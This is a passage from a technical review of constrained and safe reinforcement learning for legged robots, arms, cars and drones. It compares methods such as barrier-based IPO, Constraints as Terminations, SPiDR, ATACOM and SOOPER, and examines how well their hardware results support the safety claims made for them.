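Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis (2020), in *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization*, made an early attempt to train a real robot, the four-legged ANYmal, under constraints. They treated walking as a constrained Markov decision process and ran the trained policy on hardware. According to Kim and colleagues, the method still needed many reward terms and a generator of reference motions. It also handled several constraints as penalties with hand-chosen coefficients.

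Designers of walking controllers often use ten or more reward terms, many of them penalties for hitting a joint limit or moving unnaturally, and finding good weights can take months. To remove most of this work, Kim and colleagues kept only three terms, which penalise joint torque, abrupt changes in the motor commands, and the difference between the commanded and actual velocity. They turned everything else into 11 constraints.

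Six of the eleven constraints limit how often something undesirable happens. They cover joint angles, joint velocities and joint torques outside their permitted ranges, contact between the ground and any part other than the feet, a body that is too low or too tilted, and feet that are out of step with the chosen gait. The other five limit the average of a quantity, such as how fast the feet slip or how differently the left and right sides move. Most of these averages have physical units, which makes the limits easy to set. For example, an engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet at least 10 centimetres sets the limit to -0.1 metres, which is negative because the constraint sets an upper bound.

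The training algorithm is a version of IPO, the logarithmic barrier method, which needs a feasible policy to start from. A randomly initialised network is unlikely to satisfy 11 limits at once. Kim and colleagues therefore replace each limit d with a temporary one, recalculated at every update:

temporary limit = max(d, J_C(π_k) + αd).

If the current policy's cost is over the limit, the temporary limit is set just above that cost. For example, with α = 0.02, a limit of 10 and a cost of 50, the temporary limit is 50.2. This places the policy just inside a barrier, where the slope is steep and pushes the cost down. As the cost falls, the temporary limit falls with it until it reaches the original limit of 10.

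This solves the starting problem, but it also caps the weight that the algorithm can put on cost. A policy that breaks its limit is always αd inside the temporary one, so the barrier's weight stays at its maximum, 1/(tαd). In the two-route problem with Kim and colleagues' settings, t = 100 and α = 0.02, the cap is 10. Keeping the robot within its limit takes a weight of 20, so a robot that starts on the fast route would stay there. Kim and colleagues rescale the estimated advantages, so these numbers don't carry over to their robots, but their experiments show the same kind of failure. When they made either t or α ten times larger, unwanted body motion settled at about 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. When they reduced t to 10, the robot met every limit with a wide margin but followed commands less well.

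The algorithm also has to estimate future costs for every constraint. For ten constraints, a single network with a separate output for each cost used 100,000 parameters, whereas ten separate networks used a million and took more than twice as long. CPO's computing time grew with the number of constraints, while the barrier method's hardly changed. Kim and colleagues also tried the clipped penalty method P3O, which earned less reward and ended with four of its costs exactly at their limits. This agrees with the simpler tests described earlier, in which the barrier method left a margin and the clipped penalty did not.

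### Seven robots in simulation

Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas. The robots' masses ranged from 11 to 135 kilograms, and all seven met every limit in simulation. The torque coefficient was the only reward coefficient that differed between robots.

Kim and colleagues also adjusted some constraints. They matched the limits on foot and body height to each robot's size, allowed Atlas more foot slip, and set the range of its hip joints by watching online videos of the robot. They argue that this is easier than tuning reward weights because the limits have a physical meaning. That is plausible, but someone still has to make these adjustments for each new robot.

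A comparison with a conventional reward supports Kim and colleagues' argument. They tuned 12 reward terms for Raibo, a four-legged robot, and then used the same terms for ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. The resulting controller followed commands much less accurately and held its joints far from their normal positions. The transfer worked when they used constraints. But on Raibo itself, the conventional reward gave better tracking, with an average error of 0.36, compared with 0.50 with constraints. They traced the difference to the formula for the tracking reward. When they used the conventional formula with the constraints, the error fell to 0.37.

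They also counted the rounds of training and adjustment needed to fix a simulated robot that hit the ground with its body, slipped and used the wrong gait. They needed nine rounds with penalties and three with constraints. With penalties, they raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000 before moving on to the next problem, and fixing the gait made the slipping slightly worse. With constraints, they added one limit at a time. The count of nine is only a rough guide because the engineers chose the penalty weights themselves and already knew which method they favoured.

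### Raibo outdoors

Kim and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy under constraints, using information available only in the simulator, such as the friction of the ground and the exact shape of the terrain. They then trained a "student" policy, which controlled the real robots, to copy the teacher's actions using only the robot's own sensors. Training took about 24 hours for the teacher and 8 for the student on one consumer graphics card. Because the student's training contained no constraints, it is as safe as the teacher only to the extent that it copies the teacher accurately, which makes measurements on the real robot especially important.

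The student controllers ran on Raibo and on the smaller Mini-cheetah. Both robots walked without cameras over slippery hills, stairs, loose planks and piles of leaves. Raibo also ran on grass at 2 metres per second and climbed a slope of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second. These results show that the controllers were robust, but not that they satisfied their constraints, because a robot can climb a slope while exceeding its torque limit at every step.

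Kim and colleagues checked three of the 11 constraints on hardware, using about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo's outdoor walks. For each constraint, the table compares the fraction of joint readings outside the permitted range on these walks with the fraction at the end of training in simulation. Because Raibo has 12 joints, at least one joint could have been out of range for anywhere from one to 12 times the measured fraction of the time. The last column gives the shortest and longest possible totals for the 25 minutes.

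| Constraint | Limit | Cost in simulation | Cost outdoors | Time with a joint out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 10 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Joint velocity | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 2 to 18 seconds |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 3 to 36 seconds |

All three costs were far below their limits outdoors, so the constraints held as the engineers had written them. But those constraints allowed joints to leave their range some of the time. The joint-range cost had a limit of 0.025, which would allow one of the 12 joints to be out of range 30 per cent of the time. Whether the actual violations mattered depends on how far each joint went beyond its range, which this cost does not measure.

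The torque cost doubled from simulation to the outdoor test, while the other two costs fell. Because the terrain differed, this is weak evidence about the simulator's accuracy, but with a limit of 0.0015 the policy would have met the torque constraint in simulation and violated it outdoors. Kim and colleagues chose these three constraints because the robot's sensors can measure them directly, and published no outdoor figures for the other eight, including body contact and foot slip. For Mini-cheetah, the evidence of safety is that it kept walking.

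### Ending the reward after a violation

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, proposed a simpler method, Constraints as Terminations. Engineers often end a training episode when a robot falls, so that it loses the reward it could still have earned. CaT extends this to every constraint, but a violation ends the reward only with some probability. For each constraint, this probability is

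p · min(1, excess / largest recent excess),

and the algorithm uses the highest value among all the constraints. The simulated robot carries on moving. The algorithm simply multiplies its reward at that step and all later steps by one minus the probability.

A robot that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 expects a total of 100. If a violation ends the reward with probability 0.25, the expected total falls by 25, to 75. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, this loss also grows tenfold, whereas a multiplier method would have to find a new weight. The probability for a given violation also rises as training goes on. An excess torque of 0.5 newton metres gets a quarter of the maximum probability when the largest recent excess is 2, but the full maximum once the largest is 0.5.

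Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for hard foot impacts. For all other constraints, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The gradual increase was essential because the robot learned nothing when every violation was certain to end the reward. An untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it never received the rewards it could have learned from.

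CaT has no equivalent of the limit d. The designer can state that no joint should apply more than 3 newton metres, but not that joints may exceed this in at most 1 per cent of steps. How often the trained robot breaks the rule depends on p and on the difficulty of the task, so the designer has to measure it after training. In this respect CaT is closer to a penalty than to the other methods in this report, though its penalty adjusts automatically.

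*Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) compared constrained algorithms for walking robots and used a modified P3O on a four-legged robot with wheels. *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), a conference paper on the same question, covers five algorithms. Chane-Sane and colleagues built their own version of P3O to compare with CaT, using techniques from Kim and colleagues and from a group at ETH Zurich. They credit both groups with safer policies and easier reward tuning, but object to the extra networks and formulas their methods require. On flat ground in simulation, CaT exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for their version of P3O, and earned 15 per cent more reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues had to change P3O's set-up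 to make it learn at all, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap.

### Success and safety on an obstacle course

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested their controllers on a real Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with fairly weak motors. It had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and get onto a platform 24 centimetres high, roughly the height of its own body. The researchers trained each version of the controller four times and gave each resulting policy ten attempts at each of these four tasks, or 160 attempts per version. Training for this terrain took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

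One version rewarded the robot for following the commanded velocity, as usual. A second made this task a constraint, so the robot lost future reward whenever it strayed too far from that velocity. Both versions switched off "style" constraints, such as keeping the body level, on rough ground, while a third enforced them everywhere. Each cell of the table gives the success rate, then the percentage of time in which at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

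| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task as reward | 100%, 0.08% | 42.5%, 0.3% | 97.5%, 0.3% | 77.5%, 1.1% | 79.4%, 0.5% |
| Task as constraint | 97.5%, 0.5% | 85%, 1.8% | 95%, 1.2% | 85%, 3.4% | 90.6%, 1.7% |
| Style always enforced | 50%, 2.5% | 40%, 4.8% | 30%, 2.0% | 17.5%, 5.4% | 34.4%, 3.7% |

The version with the most successes broke the torque limit more than three times as often as the safest one. Much of its advantage in successes came from the sideways stairs, which the safest version often did not climb. A video of completed climbs would make the most successful version look best, and only the torque measurements show its additional violations. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that this version explored unsafe behaviour more readily because its training also counted failing at the task as a violation.

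The average of 0.5 per cent is in the same range as Raibo's torque result, which is between 0.2 and 2.4 per cent when counted in the same way. Cameras around the laboratory tracked Solo-12's position and supplied a map of the ground, help that Raibo did not have. Chane-Sane and colleagues reported violation rates on hardware only for torque, one of more than 60 constraints.

Robot engineers have since extended the idea of a task made up only of constraints. They used it to train Tachyon 3, a robot with six wheels on telescopic legs, to stand up. Multipliers automatically set the weight of each requirement. They tested the method in simulation and on the real robot.

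### Charging for uncertainty

None of these methods allows explicitly for errors in the simulator. The method that As and colleagues call SPiDR does so by adding a charge to the cost wherever the randomised simulators disagree. At every step, the algorithm gives the same state and action to n simulators with different physical properties and compares the next states they predict. It calculates the variance of each component of the predicted state, such as a joint angle or the body's speed, and adds these variances together. The robot then trains with the cost

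c + λv,

where v is the total variance and λ sets the size of the charge. When a simulated four-legged robot stumbled or flipped over, v rose sharply, because small differences in friction or mass lead to very different outcomes at such moments.

In the two-route problem, suppose that the simulators disagree about the fast route on the uncertain floor and that λv raises its expected cost from 0.2 to 0.3. The robot then takes that route only one time in six. If the real floor is slippery, the real cost is exactly 0.05, which is within the limit. The expected return falls from 7 to about 6.67. If λ is half as large, the robot takes the fast route one time in five, and its cost on the slippery floor is 0.06, still above the limit.

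As and colleagues prove that a policy meets its limit on the real robot if the penalty used in training is at least as large as the harm that the simulator's errors could do. Calculating that harm requires data from the real robot, which zero-shot transfer does without, so in practice the engineer has to choose λ by judgement. The variance also may not reflect an error that all the simulators share. If none of them models how a tyre deforms, their predictions may agree and still be wrong. In simulated tests, however, SPiDR met the limits on all six tasks, including a racing task where the training simulator left out some of the physics, while ordinary domain randomisation failed on all six.

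As and colleagues tested policies on real hardware, giving each policy five trials on a fast remote-controlled car or ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They measured each policy's cost both in simulation and in reality. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines, while those trained with SPiDR met it in both settings. This is the most direct evidence so far that meeting a limit in simulation does not guarantee meeting it in reality.

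SPiDR's extra caution did little to reduce performance. On the Go1, policies trained with SPiDR and with domain randomisation lost about the same amount of reward in the move to the real robot. The car did better with SPiDR, because with domain randomisation it drove too fast and often overshot its target. As and colleagues also tested RAMU, an earlier method designed to withstand errors in the simulator. With RAMU's default settings, the Go1 followed commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial. They did not tune RAMU for this robot, so its result may improve with better settings.

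SPiDR works with several training algorithms, and a second Go1 experiment, using PPO, showed the same pattern. In tests on three simulated robots, eight additional simulators were enough to satisfy the constraint. Using up to 32 barely slowed training, which took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, transferred policies to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie, a very small drone. Their algorithm changes how each update is chosen. Let g and b again be the gradients of return and cost, and c the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit. The algorithm looks for the direction ξ that is closest to g among those that satisfy

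αc + bᵀξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0,

and moves the parameters by hξ, where h is the step size.

The first two terms control how quickly the policy's cost may approach its limit. If αh = 0.1 and the cost is 0.5 below the limit, it may rise by at most a tenth of that gap, or 0.05, in one update. If the cost is 0.5 above the limit, it must fall by at least 0.05. The third term leaves a margin for error, because the cost is not a linear function of the parameters and the estimate becomes less accurate with longer steps.

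For the two-parameter robot that is 0.2 below its limit, with α = β = 1, CPO's step was (0.20, 0.98), which used all the remaining room. The new rule gives the direction (−0.16, 0.84). The robot still lengthens its stride, but it cuts corners slightly less than before, even though the limit would let it cut them more. With exact gradients and small enough steps, a policy that starts feasible stays feasible at every update. Mestres and colleagues prove that when the algorithm has to estimate the gradients, any violation stays below a certain margin with high probability. This margin shrinks with more episodes and smaller systematic errors in the estimates.

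The algorithm computes the usual PPO update and keeps it if it satisfies the rule. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest update that does. This check applies only during training, so the finished robot has no runtime safety filter.

### From expected cost to the probability of an accident

The theory also covers chance constraints, which limit the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. Training directly with one tended to stall, possibly because a single yes or no per episode gives the algorithm so little information, so Mestres and colleagues used a cost for each step. In an episode of N steps, the cost is 1 − δ/N for an unsafe step and −δ/N for a safe one. (The version they ran also rewards the robot slightly for keeping its distance from the boundary.) If the expected total cost is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most δ, and so is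 the probability of having any unsafe step. For the humanoid, δ was 0.1, which would allow a violation in one episode out of ten.

This argument requires every step to count equally, but the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. An episode of 10 seconds at 50 steps per second has 500 steps, and the last one has less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first. By the paper's formula, this loosens the bound on the probability about 30 times, from 0.1 to 3, which is uninformative because no probability can be higher than 1. The program used in the experiments averages future costs from every recorded step, so late violations do influence training, but the proof does not cover this version.

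Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not satisfy some of the theory's assumptions, including those about step size and the number of episodes, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. For the squatting policy, which has more than 160,000 parameters, the theorem requires about 800 million episodes per update, assuming that each component of the cost gradient estimated from one episode lies between −1 and 1, that a sampling error of 0.1 is acceptable, and that each update may fail with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The experiments used only 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots. The safety margin also depends on the systematic errors introduced by PPO, for which Mestres and colleagues have no tight estimate.

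The proofs therefore explain the design of the update, but the case for the trained robots' safety has to come from the experiments.

### Squatting, crawling and avoiding obstacles

In the most detailed comparison, the simulated G1 had to copy a human squatting motion while keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. Mestres and colleagues trained each method five times and counted the episodes with at least one violation. Their algorithm was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. It performed the motion better than CPO and about as well as PPO-Lagrangian.

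Ordinary PPO with a penalty for violations did about as well as the new algorithm when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight was hard to find and differed greatly between tasks. The new algorithm also has settings to choose, and one of them, α, was 0.1 for the drone and 0.00002 for the humanoid. Mestres and colleagues report, however, that the drone's settings needed little tuning.

For crawling, the robot had to keep its head and base below 0.2 metres. For walking, the constraints covered its height, tilt and balance over its feet. The new algorithm broke the constraints much less often than ordinary PPO, which had no penalty for violations in these tasks. The comparisons show that the constraints had an effect, but not that the new algorithm enforces them better than other algorithms do.

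The drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds while avoiding obstacles, some of which flew towards it. In this test, ordinary PPO did include penalties for coming too close to obstacles, but it still had more violations than the constrained method. Raising the penalties made its training unstable. Mestres and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might have made PPO safer.

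All these violation rates come from the simulator. On hardware, the G1 needed no further training to perform the movements it had learned, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues document this with photographs and videos, but do not report how many trials they ran or how often the real robots broke a limit. A video can show that the drone missed an obstacle, but it is much less useful for checking whether the drone kept the required 10 centimetres away or whether the humanoid's base ever dropped to 39 centimetres during a squat.

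## Can the limits hold while a robot is still learning?

The robots in the previous section learned in a simulator, where a fall damages nothing. On hardware, trial and error conflicts with safety, because a robot with no model of its surroundings and no earlier data can discover that an action is harmful only by trying it. In the two-route problem, a robot that doesn't know the risk of the fast route will have its first collision there after five trips on average. To be 95 per cent confident that a route causes collisions on fewer than one trip in 20, the robot has to complete 59 trips in a row without a collision. To be equally confident that the rate is below one trip in 1,000, it has to complete about 3,000.

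Constrained algorithms don't remove this problem, because CPO and the multiplier methods both rely on costs that the agent has already incurred. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues conclude in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) that such methods are unsuitable for adapting a robot while it is working, because they often break constraints before they reach a safe policy.

Simulation avoids the conflict as long as the simulator includes whatever the task depends on. Liu and colleagues trained a robot arm to play air hockey in a simulator, where it scored on 87 per cent of its shots. On the real table it scored on 12 per cent, because small errors in the simulated motion of the arm and puck sent the shots off target. Some surfaces, such as foam mattresses, are hard to simulate. In such cases, the robot has to learn partly on hardware, and engineers have to supply knowledge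 in advance to replace some of the trial and error.

### Limiting a walking robot's tilt

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, supplied very little. They trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kilograms, from randomly initialised networks and without simulated data. The only safety constraint concerned the tilt of its body. At each step, the algorithm calculates

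min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|),

where pitch is the forward or backward tilt and roll is the sideways tilt. A multiplier method pushes the average of this number to zero or above. The underlying algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience as well as new data and therefore needs less time on the robot.

The constraint discourages falls but can't rule them out, because it applies to an average and upright steps can offset dangerous ones. An upright robot scores 15 and one pitched forward by 30 degrees scores −15, so a robot that spent half its time in each position would just satisfy the constraint.

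Minitaur learned to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground in about 1.5 hours. Two of the three training runs needed no help from a person, and the third needed two manual resets when the robot got stuck in a corner. Learning took 5.5 hours on a memory-foam mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats with crevices. These surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets, largely because the training areas were smaller.

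Manual resets are a poor measure of safety, however. Minitaur had a hand-designed routine for standing up, so it could fall and recover without anyone intervening. A scheduler also prevented many interventions by choosing whichever walking direction led back towards the centre of the training area. An earlier experiment without this scheduler needed hundreds of interventions in a single run.

Ha and colleagues counted falls only in simulation. The simulated robot fell about 40 times while learning with the constraint and more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, but finding that weight on a real robot would require several training runs, each with its own falls. Forty falls may be acceptable for a light robot that can get up by itself, but probably not for a heavy humanoid.

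### Handing over to a recovery controller

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used a recovery controller to keep the robot from falling. A "learner" policy practises the task until the robot enters a state that the engineers consider close to danger. The recovery controller then takes over and tries to bring the robot back to a stable stance. For the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kilograms, these states included any body height outside 20 to 30 centimetres and any tilt of more than about 15 degrees.

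Returning control to the learner too early can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. The algorithm therefore uses a simplified model of the robot to predict what the learner would do next, and returns control only if the robot would stay out of danger for a set number of steps. The learner loses one unit of reward for every step the recovery controller is active, so it gradually learns to avoid triggering that controller.

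In simulation, Yang and colleagues tested different prediction lengths on a "catwalk" task, in which a larger robot had to walk with its left and right feet close together. Each time step lasts 0.016 seconds. The last row shows Recovery RL, an older method that uses a trained network to predict danger.

| Prediction length | Falls | Uses of recovery controller | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
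| 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking ahead by about a third of a second reduced falls by 63 per cent with little loss of reward. Widening the set of danger states worked less well. With the strictest thresholds and a prediction length of 10, falls decreased from 335 to 275, but the reward dropped to 677 because the learner had too little freedom to practise.

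On the real A1, the predictions took too much computing time, so Yang and colleagues switched them off and let the recovery controller act for one second at a time. The robot learned a more efficient gait in 45 minutes, using 34 per cent less energy than with its standard gait. It learned the catwalk in 29 minutes, placing its feet 41 per cent closer together than in the standard gait. It did not fall in either task. In a third task, balancing on two legs, it fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes. These times add up to 102 minutes, but the paper's abstract gives 115.

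This is a much better record than Minitaur's, but the A1 also relied on much more prior knowledge. Its learned policy adjusted the timing and placement of steps, while a conventional controller used a model of the robot to calculate the motor torques. The recovery controller was also conventional. It was tuned in simulation and worked better on hardware than a trained network. For the balancing task, the policy was also first trained in simulation.

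The learner's contribution varied by task. In the efficient-gait task, the recovery controller's share of the steps dropped from 20 per cent to almost zero. During balancing, it dropped only from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent, so the low number of falls in that task is mostly evidence that the recovery controller works, and only weak evidence that the learner became safe.

The tests were also short. Even with no falls in 74 minutes, the true rate could be as high as 2.4 falls per hour (at 95 per cent confidence, assuming a constant rate).

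### Removing the unsafe part of each action

A recovery controller waits until the robot is near danger. Liu and colleagues use a method called ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold), which changes what the learner's commands do so that no command can take the robot across a boundary. It requires a formula k(s) for each constraint, where s is the robot's state and k(s) ≤ 0 means that the state is safe. The algorithm adds a variable μ for the remaining margin, so that

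k(s) + μ = 0.

The combinations of state and margin that satisfy this equation form the constraint manifold. At each step, the algorithm uses a model of the robot to find the directions of movement that keep the equation true, and the learner can choose only from these.

Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a wall, and μ is its distance from the wall in metres. With the simplest settings, a command to move at speed u produces the speed

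u · μ/√(1 + μ²).

At 1 metre from the wall, the robot moves towards it at 71 per cent of the commanded speed. This falls to 10 per cent at 10 centimetres and 1 per cent at 1 centimetre. Even a learner that issues random commands never reaches the wall if the model is correct and the speed adjusts continuously. Movement parallel to the wall is unaffected.

The method needs accurate formulas for the limits and a model of how the robot responds to commands, but no recovery controller or safe starting policy. The formulas for the air hockey arm, a seven-joint KUKA iiwa, cover its joint limits, the heights of its hand, elbow and shoulder, and the edges of the table.

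Training this arm from scratch on the real table would have taken more than 100 hours. Liu and colleagues instead started with the policy from the simulator and trained it on the real arm for 3,000 more episodes, which took about 24 hours. A second robot put the puck back after each shot. After 500 episodes, the arm played worse than at the start, because its estimates of future reward still reflected the simulator. By the end, it scored on 71 per cent of its shots, compared with 30 per cent for a conventional planning method, although the planner hit the puck harder.

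The largest constraint violation stayed close to zero in the evaluations, which consisted of 100 episodes after every 500 episodes of training. This is the best result here for long training on a real robot, but it excludes the training episodes between evaluations, when the arm was deliberately trying new actions. Liu and colleagues did count violations during training in simulation, where an arm with an accurate model broke a constraint in 0.1 per cent of episodes. They attribute these violations mainly to the control rate of 50 commands per second and to small errors in following the commands.

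In further simulations, when the model overestimated the arm's top speed, the algorithm issued commands that the arm couldn't carry out, and violations increased. Underestimating the speed generally led to fewer violations but slower shots. A low estimate is therefore safer when a robot's top speed is uncertain.

Knowledge of the surroundings matters just as much. In another test, a simple hand-written controller had to steer a simulated robot to a target past ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns at up to half the robot's top speed. The robot succeeded in almost every attempt when ATACOM had the obstacles' exact velocities. The success rate fell to 93 per cent when ATACOM estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and to 55 per cent when it treated the obstacles as stationary. When the obstacles moved at up to one and a half times the robot's speed, the success rate was only 87 per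 cent even with exact velocities. ATACOM looks only one step ahead, so the robot can get trapped between obstacles with no safe action left.

### Slowing only the approach

ATACOM also slows the robot when it moves away from a boundary. In the wall example, a robot 1 centimetre from the wall retreats at 1 per cent of the commanded speed, so it may stay near the wall for a long time.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by checking whether a command would reduce the margin. If it would, the algorithm applies the usual restriction. Otherwise, it ignores that constraint for the step, so the robot can retreat at almost full speed. The same check works for several constraints at once. With a perfect model and correct formulas, the safety guarantee doesn't change, because the algorithm gives the learner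 more freedom only when it is moving away from a boundary.

Magliano and colleagues tested the change in simulation on two air hockey arms and a quadrotor drone, with 15 runs per experiment. The agents learned faster than with the original ATACOM and generally performed better at the end. Violations were usually lower or about the same, except at the beginning of training, when the extra freedom didn't reduce them. This exception matters for learning on hardware because the policy is least competent at the beginning. Faster movements also caused small violations where the model left out the arm's torques and low-level controller. They leave learning from scratch on a real robot to future work.

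### Starting from a cautious policy

Some tasks have no simple formula for the dangerous states, but an engineer may still have a policy that is safe and not very good. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a fallback. Their algorithm, SOOPER, also trains several neural networks to predict what the robot's actions will do, and treats disagreement between the networks as a measure of uncertainty. Before each action a in state s, it checks whether

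cost so far + γ^t · Q(s, a) < d.

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes this action and then follows the cautious policy. It includes a margin for uncertainty. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the learner's action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. The networks predict a further cost of 3, and the method adds 4 for uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, the total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over. Later, more data from similar situations reduce the amount added for uncertainty to 1, which brings the total to 8, and the learner can try the action. The set of permitted actions therefore grows as the robot gathers data.

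The learner practises inside the learned model, where its mistakes cannot harm the robot. An imagined episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that this policy would still earn. This favours behaviour that earns more reward than the cautious policy and is safe enough not to trigger it. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages the learner to collect useful data.

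Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. This guarantee is stronger than CPO's, but it requires strong assumptions. The cautious policy has to be safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and the real robot has to match one of those models. Engineers therefore need to know how wrong their simulator could be, which is the same information SPiDR's guarantee requires. Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR to train the cautious policies for their simulated tests.

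SOOPER was tested on a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Averaged over five training runs on the real car, the cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the cautious one. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead. These averages don't show how often the car touched a tyre, because the cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy and a gentle touch added little to it.

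The starting policy also speeds up learning. In a simulated navigation task with a small goal, agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, while an agent that started from a policy trained with a larger goal succeeded. Another agent had the same starting policy but braked when in danger. It also stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### Filtering actions only in the simulator

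Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, filter actions during training as well, but all of the training takes place in simulation. Their filter uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For a robot approaching an obstacle, h could be the distance between them. The filter requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where the designer chooses α. With α = 2, the robot can approach at up to 2 metres per second from a distance of 1 metre, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. The filter leaves a command alone if it meets this condition and otherwise makes the smallest change that does. The learner also receives a reward term for safe commands, which teaches it to propose actions that need no correction.

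The filter needs the formula h and a simplified model of the robot's movement. This model makes the correction quick to calculate, so the filter adds little to the computation needed to simulate many robots at once. The proof covers a simplified robot that moves exactly as commanded. It shows that a rule designed for continuous time still works in a simulator with short time steps, apart from an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter.

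After training, Yang and colleagues removed the filter and ran the policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have caused policies trained without the method to fail. This experiment tested only deployment, so it doesn't show whether a G1 could learn safely on hardware. The proof also doesn't apply without the filter, because the network isn't guaranteed to have learned to propose only safe actions. Yang and colleagues accept losing that guarantee because a humanoid's limited computing power and noisy sensors make a filter harder to run on the robot itself.

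### What the advance knowledge achieves

The table compares the experiments on real robots.

| Method | Robot | Knowledge supplied in advance | Learning on hardware | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt constraint | Minitaur | Tilt formula, stand-up routine | 1.5 to 5.5 hours per surface | 0 to 2 manual resets per run on flat ground, 20 to 30 on harder surfaces |
| Recovery controller | A1 | Danger thresholds, robot model, walking and recovery controllers | 102 minutes over three tasks | Fewer than 5 falls, all while balancing |
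| ATACOM | KUKA arm | Constraint formulas, robot model, policy from simulation | About 24 hours | Largest violation near zero in evaluations |
| SOOPER | Race car | Cautious policy, bounds on model error | Five training runs | Average cost within the limit |
| CBF-RL | G1 humanoid | Barrier formula, simplified robot model | None | No learning on hardware |

More knowledge goes with fewer failures, but the table doesn't establish how much of the improvement comes from the knowledge, because the robots, tasks and definitions of failure also differ. A stationary arm, for example, can't fall over. The simulations in which only one factor changed are better evidence. In those, the constraint on tilt and the longer predictions each prevented more than half of the falls.

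*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. ATACOM and SOOPER have formal guarantees, but these apply only if the model or the cautious policy is as good as the proof assumes. The hardware evidence for each method is empirical and comes from one kind of machine.

The choice of method probably depends on which knowledge is easiest to get right. A factory arm has known joint limits and a good model, which suits ATACOM. A walking robot can lose its balance in ways that are hard to write as a formula, so a reliable recovery controller is more useful. If a simulator produces a safe but slow policy, SOOPER can improve it on the real robot. An engineer with none of these can still use a constraint like Minitaur's, but the robot will probably fall while it learns.

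## What must be specified before training, and what does meeting the specification guarantee?

All the methods described so far start from a task specification that people have to write. A policy that meets it is safe only in the narrow sense that it keeps the harms the designer listed within the chosen limits, in conditions like those of training, and usually only on average. A policy can meet an average limit and still cause rare disasters. Stricter constraints can rule these out, but they tend to reduce reward and are harder to train with, and no constraint covers a hazard that the designer left out.

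### What the designer has to decide

The designer has to write a reward and, for each kind of harm, a cost function and a limit. Three other choices are easier to overlook. The form of the constraint determines whether the limit applies to an average, a probability or every step. The horizon determines how long an episode lasts and how much late harm counts. The training conditions determine which floors, obstacles and commands the robot encounters.

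In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues supply the cost functions but leave the form of the constraint to the algorithm and the limit to the human designer. Kim and colleagues had to specify more for their walking robots, including three reward terms, 11 constraints, permitted ranges for joint angles and body height, five types of simulated terrain, and the ranges for domain randomisation. Some numbers came from the robot's description file, which lists what its motors can do. Setting the limits for foot slip and unwanted body motion took some trial and error, because they chose those limits after looking at logs from training.

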